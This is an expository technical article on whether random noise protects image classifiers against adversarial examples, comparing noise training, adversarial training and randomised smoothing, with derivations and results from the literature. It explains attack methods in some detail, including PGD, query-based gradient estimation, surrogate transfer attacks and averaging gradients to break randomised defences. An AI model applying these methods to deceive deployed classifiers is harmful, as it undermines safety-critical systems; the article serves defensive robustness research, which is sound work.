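# Random noise as protection for machine-learning models against attackers with limited computing power or knowledge

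## What attackers know, what they can compute, and what a defender can minimise

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately changes its inputs. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph and "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary data can fail on an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice. The best-tested remedy is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly computes damaging changes to the training inputs and trains the model on the changed inputs. This takes a lot of computing time and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Random noise takes much less computing time, because a computer can generate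 it without searching for damaging changes. Whether noise protects a model well enough depends on the attacker, and many attackers cannot find the most damaging change.

### An image, and how far an attacker may change it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. In the usual example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moved each value by 0.007 in that direction. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's scale, 0.007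 is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

Researchers restrict the attacker to small changes, since someone who may swap the panda for a real gibbon has shown nothing about the model. The restriction is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm, which is a rule for turning the whole change into a single number. If $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$ lists the change to each pixel value, the two common norms are

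$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to $\epsilon$. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested defences on it with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and with an L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget lets the attacker change one number by 0.5, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each. A change of 8/255 to every number has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so budgets in the two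 norms need converting before they can be compared.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly. A malware author, for example, does not care how many bytes change, as long as the program still does its damage and gets past the detector. Carlini and colleagues defend the budgets as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

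### What the attacker knows

An attacker can be weaker than the worst case because it has too little information or too little computing power. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) classifies attackers in the same way, by their access to the model and their computing resources.

The most informed attacker has full access (white-box) and knows the model's weights and the defence. Internal teams have this kind of knowledge, and *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) points out that open-source models are particularly exposed because anyone can download them.

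A query attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, which reveal more in some systems than in others. A photo-tagging service might return a score for every class, so an attacker who alters a picture slightly and sees the "panda" score drop from 0.58 to 0.55 knows to continue in that direction. A website with an indecency filter reveals only a label, by either posting the picture or rejecting it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes working attacks for both situations.

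Attackers who cannot query the target can still build their own surrogate model, compute an attack on it and send the resulting input to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this transfer attack strictly, with full access to the surrogate and zero queries to the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) gives an example from network security, in which the attacker trains a surrogate classifier on labelled public traffic data without ever querying the classifier in use.

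The literature often calls all of these attackers "black-box", but some papers divide them further. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds a grey-box attacker between black-box and white-box, who might know the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a "no-box" attacker, who has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

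Withholding information from attackers leaves the model as fragile as before. OpenAI illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a defender switches a classifier from returning probabilities to returning only the most likely class. The attacker can no longer see which small changes help, but the classifier still misclassifies the same altered pictures, and an attacker who trains a surrogate model has a good chance of finding them.

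A defender also should not rely on keeping the defence secret. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when everything but the key is public. They see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who do not know that it exists. Fresh random noise satisfies the principle because the attacker may know the distribution, but each draw is new and stays secret. A fixed random vector added to every output would fail, because anyone could recover it by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

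### What the attacker can afford

The most obvious component of an attacker's effort is computing time. Someone with a laptop can run a one-step attack like the one on the panda, which needs a single gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the model's error responds to each pixel value. A better-equipped attacker can take hundreds of steps from many starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compare limiting the attacker's computation to the practice in cryptography, where a scheme need only resist opponents who can do a feasible amount of work. They limit the attacker to gradient-based methods, reasoning that nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses them.

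Attackers who rely on queries may be limited by how many they can make. Li and colleagues describe a simple method that estimates the gradient by nudging each input number up and then down. One gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Other methods need fewer queries, but a service can still limit attackers by charging per query or blocking suspicious accounts.

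Skill is harder to measure. Someone who runs downloaded attack software unchanged differs greatly in skill from someone who studies the defence and rewrites the attack to suit it, even when both have the same access and hardware.

### Three losses

A model's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is large when the model, with weights $\theta$, gives little probability to the correct class $y$ of the input $x$. Training consists of adjusting $\theta$ to make some average of this number small, and the defender chooses which. Ordinary training minimises the loss on clean data,

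$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. Noise training adds random changes $\delta$ from a fixed distribution $P$ and minimises the expected loss under noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training aims at the worst-case loss, the highest loss over all changes within the budget:

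$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, compares training methods of all these kinds. It also measures probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. This probability relates to the expected loss under noise roughly as accuracy relates to the loss on clean data.

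If the noise always stays within the perturbation budget, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the expected loss, because a maximum is never below the average. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the loss under uniform noise. But a model can have a tiny expected loss under noise and still have a very large loss at some nearby input, so a small expected loss does not guarantee a small worst-case loss.

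This is also why the average and the maximum need different computations. To estimate an average, one draws samples and takes their mean. Carlini and colleagues put the number needed at a few hundred or a few thousand. In training, even one draw per image is enough, because errors in either direction cancel over many images. Sampling can easily miss a maximum, however. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random change in a billion, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Such a failure adds almost nothing to the average, but it determines the worst case, so someone has to search for it.

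In adversarial training, the defender finds the changes to each batch of images that hurt the current model most, then updates the weights using the changed images. The old attacks may not be the most harmful ones for the updated model, so the defender has to search again after each update. A search of ten gradient steps adds about ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update, whereas noise training only adds the generation of random numbers. Even with these extra passes, the search can miss the true maximum loss but never exceed it, so the measured worst-case loss may be too low, which makes the model look safer than it is.

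### PGD and AutoAttack

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under an L-infinity budget it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, pull it back to the edge of the budget.
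5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and if time allows, begin again from other random points.

In symbols, each round computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ denotes the pulling back in step 4. The attack on the panda is a single round that starts from the original image and takes a step as large as the budget.

Such a climb may not end at the highest point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate peaks, all of very similar height. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can still fail. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice, and on one CIFAR-10 defence the model's raw scores were so large that rounding made the gradient zero for almost every pixel value, leaving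 PGD with no slope to climb. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, was enough to expose the defence's weakness.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random, guided by the model's scores. AutoAttack measures robust accuracy within a stated budget, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every one of the four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. One defence of a classifier for handwritten digits fell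 from a reported 64.25% to zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), reports the AutoAttack result for each.

AutoAttack's inventors describe it as a minimum test. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a defence that applies random blurs, rotations, noise and other transformations to each image. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the defence kept 85.46% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 6.34% against an attack they designed for this type of defence. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 61.13% and 29.91%. The attacks had the same access and budget, so the gap is a fair measure of how much a more skilful attacker can add, at least against a randomised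 defence.

### Where the noise enters

A defender can add noise during training, when the model makes a single prediction, or when it makes repeated predictions that are combined by vote, and these mechanisms have little in common.

Training with noise changes a model's weights, but the noise is gone once training ends. The finished model gives the same answer to the same input every time, so any protection against attackers must come from the function it has learned.

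A defender can add noise at answer time to a model with ordinary weights, perturbing the input, the inner layers or the output afresh for each answer. Li and colleagues describe a scheme that resizes and pads each image at random, and another that adds Gaussian noise to the input and inner layers. Such noise protects the model largely by making the attacker's measurements unreliable, since a change in score may come from the attacker's change or from the noise. An attacker can counter this by repeating each query or gradient computation and averaging the results. Croce and Hein built this into AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and found robust accuracy 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 percentage points below the published figures for three randomised models. Averaging takes more time or queries, which is a real obstacle only to an attacker short of both. Honest users also receive noisy answers,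 and in the Gaussian scheme more noise increased robustness but reduced accuracy.

In randomised smoothing, the defender trains a classifier on noisy images. To answer a query, the defender makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the majority class, or declines to answer if the vote is too close. Because the defender has already averaged over the noise, the answer is nearly stable and the attacker gains little by repeating the query. The model is protected because a small change to the input can shift the proportions of the vote only slightly. This gives a provable L2 radius around the input within which the majority class cannot change, whatever the attacker knows. Each answer requires one run of the model per noisy copy.

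### Between random noise and the worst case

An early control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that training on random noise does not protect a model even against an attacker who cannot find the worst-case change. On handwritten digits, their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by a one-step attack. Networks trained with random noise on each pixel misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, though it used the same attack as the test. A single gradient step is about the least computation a gradient-based attacker can do, and it falls well short of finding the worst-case change. This attacker did, however, have full access to the model. Attackers who must estimate the gradient from noisy answers or take it from a surrogate model are weaker, and how far training on noise can replace adversarial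 training depends on how much weaker they are.

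## Why robustness to random noise differs from robustness to the worst change

Noise training barely helped in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment because it limits only the average effect of changing a model's input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the average effect can be tiny even when the worst is large.

### What noise training penalises

Take a model with a single output $f(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared error $\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2$. Add Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the input, with each of its $d$ components drawn independently with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion describes the output well:

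$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. Now subtract $t$, square, and average over the noise. Terms with an odd power of a noise component vanish, because positive and negative draws cancel, and each squared component averages to $\sigma^2$. To second order in the noise, this leaves

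$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\tfrac12\big(f(x+\delta)-t\big)^2\Big] \approx \tfrac12\big(f(x)-t\big)^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\big(f(x)-t\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The result is the ordinary error plus a penalty on the squared length of the gradient and a curvature term that contains $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input. The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative.

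Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the curvature term drops out at the end of training. A sufficiently flexible model that minimises squared error outputs the average target for each input, and small noise shifts this best output only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the targets, $f(x)-t$ is therefore of order $\sigma^2$ too, and the whole curvature term is of order $\sigma^4$. Individual targets may still lie far from the output. (Bishop's printed formula gives the curvature term half the coefficient shown here, which makes no difference once the term vanishes.)

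The remaining objective is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, averaged over the data. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a long-established way of favouring smooth functions. A defender could minimise the penalty directly, without drawing any noise. For cross-entropy, a loss commonly used for classification, Bishop obtained a similar penalty in which the squared gradient is divided by $f(1-f)$.

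Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, described the effect in another way. A model trained on noisy inputs essentially fits a blurred version of its target, averaged over the noise distribution. They also noted that the model needs to see many more training examples before the noise averages out, so training can take more updates.

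### The same expansion for the worst change

An attacker with a small budget faces a loss that is nearly linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$. Under an L-infinity budget, the best choice is to move every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope, as in the panda attack. This adds $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. Under an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient and adds $\epsilon$ times its Euclidean length. One formula covers both cases:

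$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_{*},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm of the budget, meaning the sum of absolute values for an L-infinity budget and the Euclidean length for an L2 budget.

In this formula, the attacker's gain depends directly on the slope of the loss. The slope cancels from the average over random noise because a random change is as likely to go downhill as uphill. If the noise and the attacker's budget are both halved, the noise penalty falls to a quarter but the attacker's gain falls only to half. The noise penalty therefore understates the attacker's gain by a larger factor as the changes get smaller.

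Noise training also penalises a different norm of the gradient from the one that matters against an attacker with a per-pixel budget. Suppose one model has a slope of 1 in a single pixel value and no slope elsewhere, while another has a slope of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$ in each of 3,072 values. Both gradients have Euclidean length 1, so noise training penalises them equally and does not favour the safer model. But the absolute slopes add up to 1 in the first model and about 55 in the second, so the attacker can shift the second model's output about 55 times as far.

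### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

The size of the gap is easy to compute for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier takes a CIFAR-10 image $x$, which has $d = 3072$ numbers, and computes the score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose also that the weights all have the same size, $|w_i| = w$, but can each be positive or negative.

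An attacker who may change each number by up to $\epsilon$ moves all of them against the score, for a total shift of

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = 3072\,\epsilon w.$$

Uniform noise within the same budget has a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$ in each number. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the standard deviation of the random shift is

$$\sqrt{3072\cdot w^2\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}} = \sqrt{1024}\;\epsilon w = 32\,\epsilon w.$$

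The worst change therefore shifts the score by $3072/32 = 96$ times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise. In general, this ratio is $\sqrt{3d}$. The contributions of the worst change all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to $d$, while random contributions mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

With $w = 1$ and the usual budget of 8/255, noise typically shifts the score by about 1.0, while the worst change shifts it by 96.4. If a correctly classified image has a score of 10, noise would have to shift it by about ten standard deviations to change the answer, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion. To change the answer, an attacker needs to change each number by only 10/3072, or about 0.0033, which is roughly a tenth of the budget and less than one step on the 8-bit scale.

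The gap is even larger for the loss. If the loss is squared error and the score equals its target before the input changes, the loss starts at zero, and its worst-case value is $96^2 = 9216$ times its average under noise.

For arbitrary weights, the ratio is $\sqrt3\,\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. It ranges from about 1.7, when only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, to 96, when all weights have equal size. Under an L2 budget, a random change of a given length typically shifts the score by $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1/55, of the largest shift possible with a change of that length, regardless of how the weights are distributed.

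Noise strong enough to close the gap would destroy nearly all of the picture. In the equal-weight example, random shifts would have a standard deviation as large as the worst shift at 8/255 only if the noise ranged over about ±3.0 in every number, and the numbers themselves only run from 0 to 1.

### How the gap grows with dimension

Neural networks are not linear, so their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the answer switches from one class to another, can curve. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how curved a boundary can be while the linear result still holds. Using Euclidean length, they compared the shortest distance $r$ from an image to the boundary with the distance along a random direction.

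When the number of dimensions $d$ is high, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the decision boundary. Only about $1/\sqrt d$ of each step in a random direction leads towards the boundary, so the distance to it is typically about $\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance. This is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The actual ratio varies widely between random directions, since some run nearly parallel to the boundary.

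Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker between random noise and the worst change, who is limited to $m$ randomly chosen directions but can choose the best combination of them. This attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one that works. With 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is 10. Searching a small share of the directions therefore removes much of the protection that a model seems to have against purely random changes. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random, and still found an imperceptible change that made a network label the picture "pineapple".

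For curved boundaries, they defined curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each boundary point, take the largest ball that touches the point and stays entirely on one side, and do the same on the other side. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule holds with high probability, up to constant factors, if

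$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

for the boundary with every nearby class. The number $\zeta$ is close to 1 for large $m$ and much larger for a single direction. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, the balls must have a radius of at least $500\,\zeta$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the requirement rises to $15{,}360\,\zeta$ times that distance.

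This condition is demanding, and the full curvature of a network's boundary is hard to measure. Fawzi and colleagues instead tested the prediction on four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaging over 1,000 images for each network, they found distances between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones for every $m$ from the full dimension down to 1% of it. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. The measurements support the rule for attackers with a few dozen directions or more. For a single random direction, the evidence is the theorem and example pictures in which the noise had to be plainly visible before the network failed.

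### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to predict how close an adversarial example is. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance $r$. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise this component has standard deviation $\sigma$ in any number of dimensions. The classifier errs when the component exceeds $r$, so the error rate is $p = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Solving for the distance gives

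$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For an error rate of 1% and $\sigma = 0.1$, the inverse normal function gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d = 0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. A model that classifies 99% of these noisy images correctly can therefore fail after a change 24 times shorter than the noise.

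Even large reductions in the error rate move the boundary only a little farther away. At the same noise level, an error rate of one in a thousand corresponds to a distance of 0.31, and one in a million to 0.48. To reach 0.5, the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the model must fail on no more than about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. A tester who sees no failures in a few thousand noisy copies of an image therefore cannot conclude that the image is safe within that budget.

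Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction, whether or not the network had trained on noise. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.08$ as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, so the error rate for one wrong class does not show how far the image is from errors of every other class.

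Noise and adversarial examples are therefore closely related, even though their sizes differ so much. Training on noise can improve adversarial robustness because fewer errors in noise mean a more distant boundary. Ford and colleagues found that noise training increased both the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on tolerated noise, while adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. But after training and testing with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. If the boundaries near those images are flat, each image has an error within a distance of 0.31, well inside the usual L2 budget.

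Part of the relationship holds for boundaries of any shape. Under the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compactly a region of given probability can be arranged, the distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error has a median of at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, provided that $p$ is below one half. Flat boundaries attain this maximum. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the model. This guarantee concerns the noisy copies, however, and an attacker usually starts from the clean image. (Applied to a vote over noisy copies, a similar formula yields the certified radius of randomised smoothing.)

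### Where the flat-boundary assumption fails

How well the formula predicts the distance from a clean image to the nearest error depends on the shape of the decision boundary. In Ford and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula, and its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate in noise implied. Adversarial training can therefore move the boundary away from the image in the directions where it is closest without improving accuracy in noise to the same degree.

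In a more extreme case, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small per-pixel changes but handled Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ worse than an ordinary network, with 78.2% accuracy against 96.9%. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The digits are almost entirely black and white, and the network appears to have learned to round each pixel value to one or the other. Rounding cancels any change too small to cross the threshold, but strong noise pushes many pixels across it. The region around an image where the network makes no errors is then shaped more like a box than like the space on one side of a plane.

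Fawzi and colleagues showed with their slices that corners between classes also break the assumption. For these reasons, measuring accuracy in noise cannot replace attacking a model as a test of robustness, although it can expose some bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, which suggests that the defences had made errors harder for an attack to find without removing them.

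### Classifiers that look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how likely a tester is to discover a nearby error by chance. Suppose again that a flat boundary lies at distance $r$, and draw a random change uniformly from a ball of radius $R$ around the image, with $R \ge r$. Their first theorem bounds the probability of crossing the boundary:

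$$P(\text{error}) \le \tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

The bound shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about one in ten million.

Sutton and colleagues' result is consistent with Ford and colleagues' because the two calculations hold different quantities fixed. Sutton and colleagues fix the Euclidean length of the random change, so each pixel value changes less in higher dimensions. Ford and colleagues fix the standard deviation $\sigma$ of Gaussian noise, so each pixel value changes by the same typical amount in any dimension. The total length of this noise grows with $\sqrt d$, and its chance of crossing a flat boundary stays the same. Testing with random changes about as long as the attack is therefore very unlikely to find the boundary, but testing with noise many times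 longer can find it.

Sutton and colleagues proved that high accuracy, nearby adversarial examples and apparent stability can all be typical at once. In their basic model, the two classes occupy balls of radius 1 with centres $2\eta$ apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between the centres. The balls overlap heavily when $\eta$ is small, but nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so almost every data point is on the correct side of the boundary and about $\eta$ from it.

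For data spread evenly through the balls, with 10,000 dimensions and $\eta = 0.05$, the theorems show that the classifier mislabels at most about two data points in a million. They also show that all but about two in a million have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1, yet a random change from a ball of radius 0.1 causes an error with a probability of at most about three in 100,000. An attacker who can compute the gradient does not have to rely on chance, because in this model the gradient points along the shortest route to the boundary.

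The result also extends to moderately warped boundaries and more general data, but it requires a gap between typical data points and the boundary. In a counterexample by Sutton and colleagues, two half-balls touch along their flat faces, and many points lie so near the boundary that random changes keep causing errors in any number of dimensions. A small margin is therefore enough to make a classifier look stable under random testing while leaving it open to attack.

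They found the same pattern in experiments on real networks. They trained a small network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked each image by moving along its gradient until the network's answer changed, up to an L2 length of 5. In the nine tasks that pair each class with the next, the attack succeeded on a median of 90% of correctly classified test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image where the attack had succeeded. At least one random change succeeded on 2.6% of these images when the changes were up to five times as long as the attack, and on 41% at ten times the length. On ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many dimensions, random changes at ten times the length succeeded on only 1.4% or 2.5% of images, depending on the network.

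If the boundary were flat and as far away as the attack was long, the theorem would give 2,000 attempts at most about a one in 5,000 chance of success, far below the 41% found on CIFAR-10. The most likely reason for the difference is that the attack, which followed a single direction, was longer than necessary. For one picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 caused an error. From that error rate, Ford and colleagues' formula would put the boundary at a distance of about 0.61. If so, the noise was 32 times as long as the shortest attack, and the gap between random and worst-case changes is wider than the experiment suggests.

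### Training the same networks on noise

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with fresh uniform noise on every image, in ranges of ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1.0 per pixel value. The networks used squared error, the loss in Bishop's main derivation, but noise this large is far beyond the small-noise limit. The table averages the test results from the nine tasks. The attackable share counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

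| Training noise per pixel value | Accuracy | Attackable share | Mean L2 length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| ±0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| ±0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| ±1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points and did not change the share of inputs open to attack. Noise drawn from balls of radius 3.2, 16 and 32, chosen to match the typical lengths of the per-pixel noise, gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to remove adversarial examples and that a defender needs adversarial training.

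The attackable share, however, counts any successful attack up to a length of 5, ten times the usual L2 budget, so a defence could push the boundary well beyond 0.5 without changing the share. The mean attack length is more informative, and it barely improved even with the strongest noise. Sutton and colleagues caution that part of that small gain may be spurious, because a less accurate network misclassifies images near the boundary before any attack, and the average excludes those images.

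Sutton and colleagues found that attacks became shorter after training with mild noise, which seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues' finding that noise training moved errors farther away. Part of the difference may come from how each group searched for errors. Ford and colleagues used PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, while Sutton and colleagues moved in a straight line along the initial gradient. If noise training smooths the model's function, so that the initial gradient points more directly toward the boundary, a straight-line attack would become shorter even if the boundary had not moved closer. Sutton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

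Noise training has worked much better on at least one artificial task. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a visual problem with a known correct boundary, using a training procedure that approximated unlimited data. They could find adversarial examples almost everywhere, and these were often obvious mistakes. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they restricted the attacker to images that the task could produce, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary, where the images were hard to classify anyway.

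The amount of training data may explain much of the contrast. Training on noise protects a model to the extent that it learns to classify new noisy images, which takes many examples. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise ($\sigma = 0.15$) until it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images, but it correctly classified only 77.5% of noisy test images.

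## Training objectives between the average and the worst case

A defender can train a model on an objective between the expected loss under noise and the worst-case loss, such as the average loss on the worst 1% of random changes. This is meant to make the model more robust than noise training does, while losing less accuracy and using less computing time than adversarial training.

### Correct under most changes

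Tolerating a few errors is easiest to justify when nobody is attacking. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Developers almost certainly cannot make such a network correct under every small change to its input, and proving it correct would take too much computation for a network of realistic size. The manufacturer must still decide whether the car is safe to use, and knowing that at least one failure exists does not help much. Since some risk is acceptable in most applications, Webb and colleagues propose measuring how probable a failure is.

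Their measure needs a distribution $p$ of changed inputs and a function $s$ that is zero or positive when the model fails. For a classifier that gives class $i$ the score $z_i$ and labels the original image $c$, they use

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c}\big(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{I} = P_{X\sim p}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big).$$

Probabilistic robustness is $1-\mathcal{I}$, the probability that the answer survives a random change.

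Plain sampling estimates $\mathcal{I}$ poorly when failures are rare, so Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting. It starts with random changes and keeps the share, say a tenth, that bring the model closest to failing. It then copies the survivors, randomly moves each copy without letting $s$ fall below the level already reached, and again keeps the tenth closest to failure. If failures have a one-in-a-billion probability, nine such rounds reach them, and multiplying the nine shares gives the estimate. When no failure turns up, the method stops at a chosen minimum probability and gives that minimum as a probable upper bound on the true value.

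*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) extended the idea from single images to whole networks. Its example is a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. Adversarial training might make the network fully robust on 80% of scans, but if noise often causes errors on the other 20%, many patients will receive a wrong diagnosis. A network that withstands 95% of random changes overall would be preferable, even if fewer scans were safe from every possible change.

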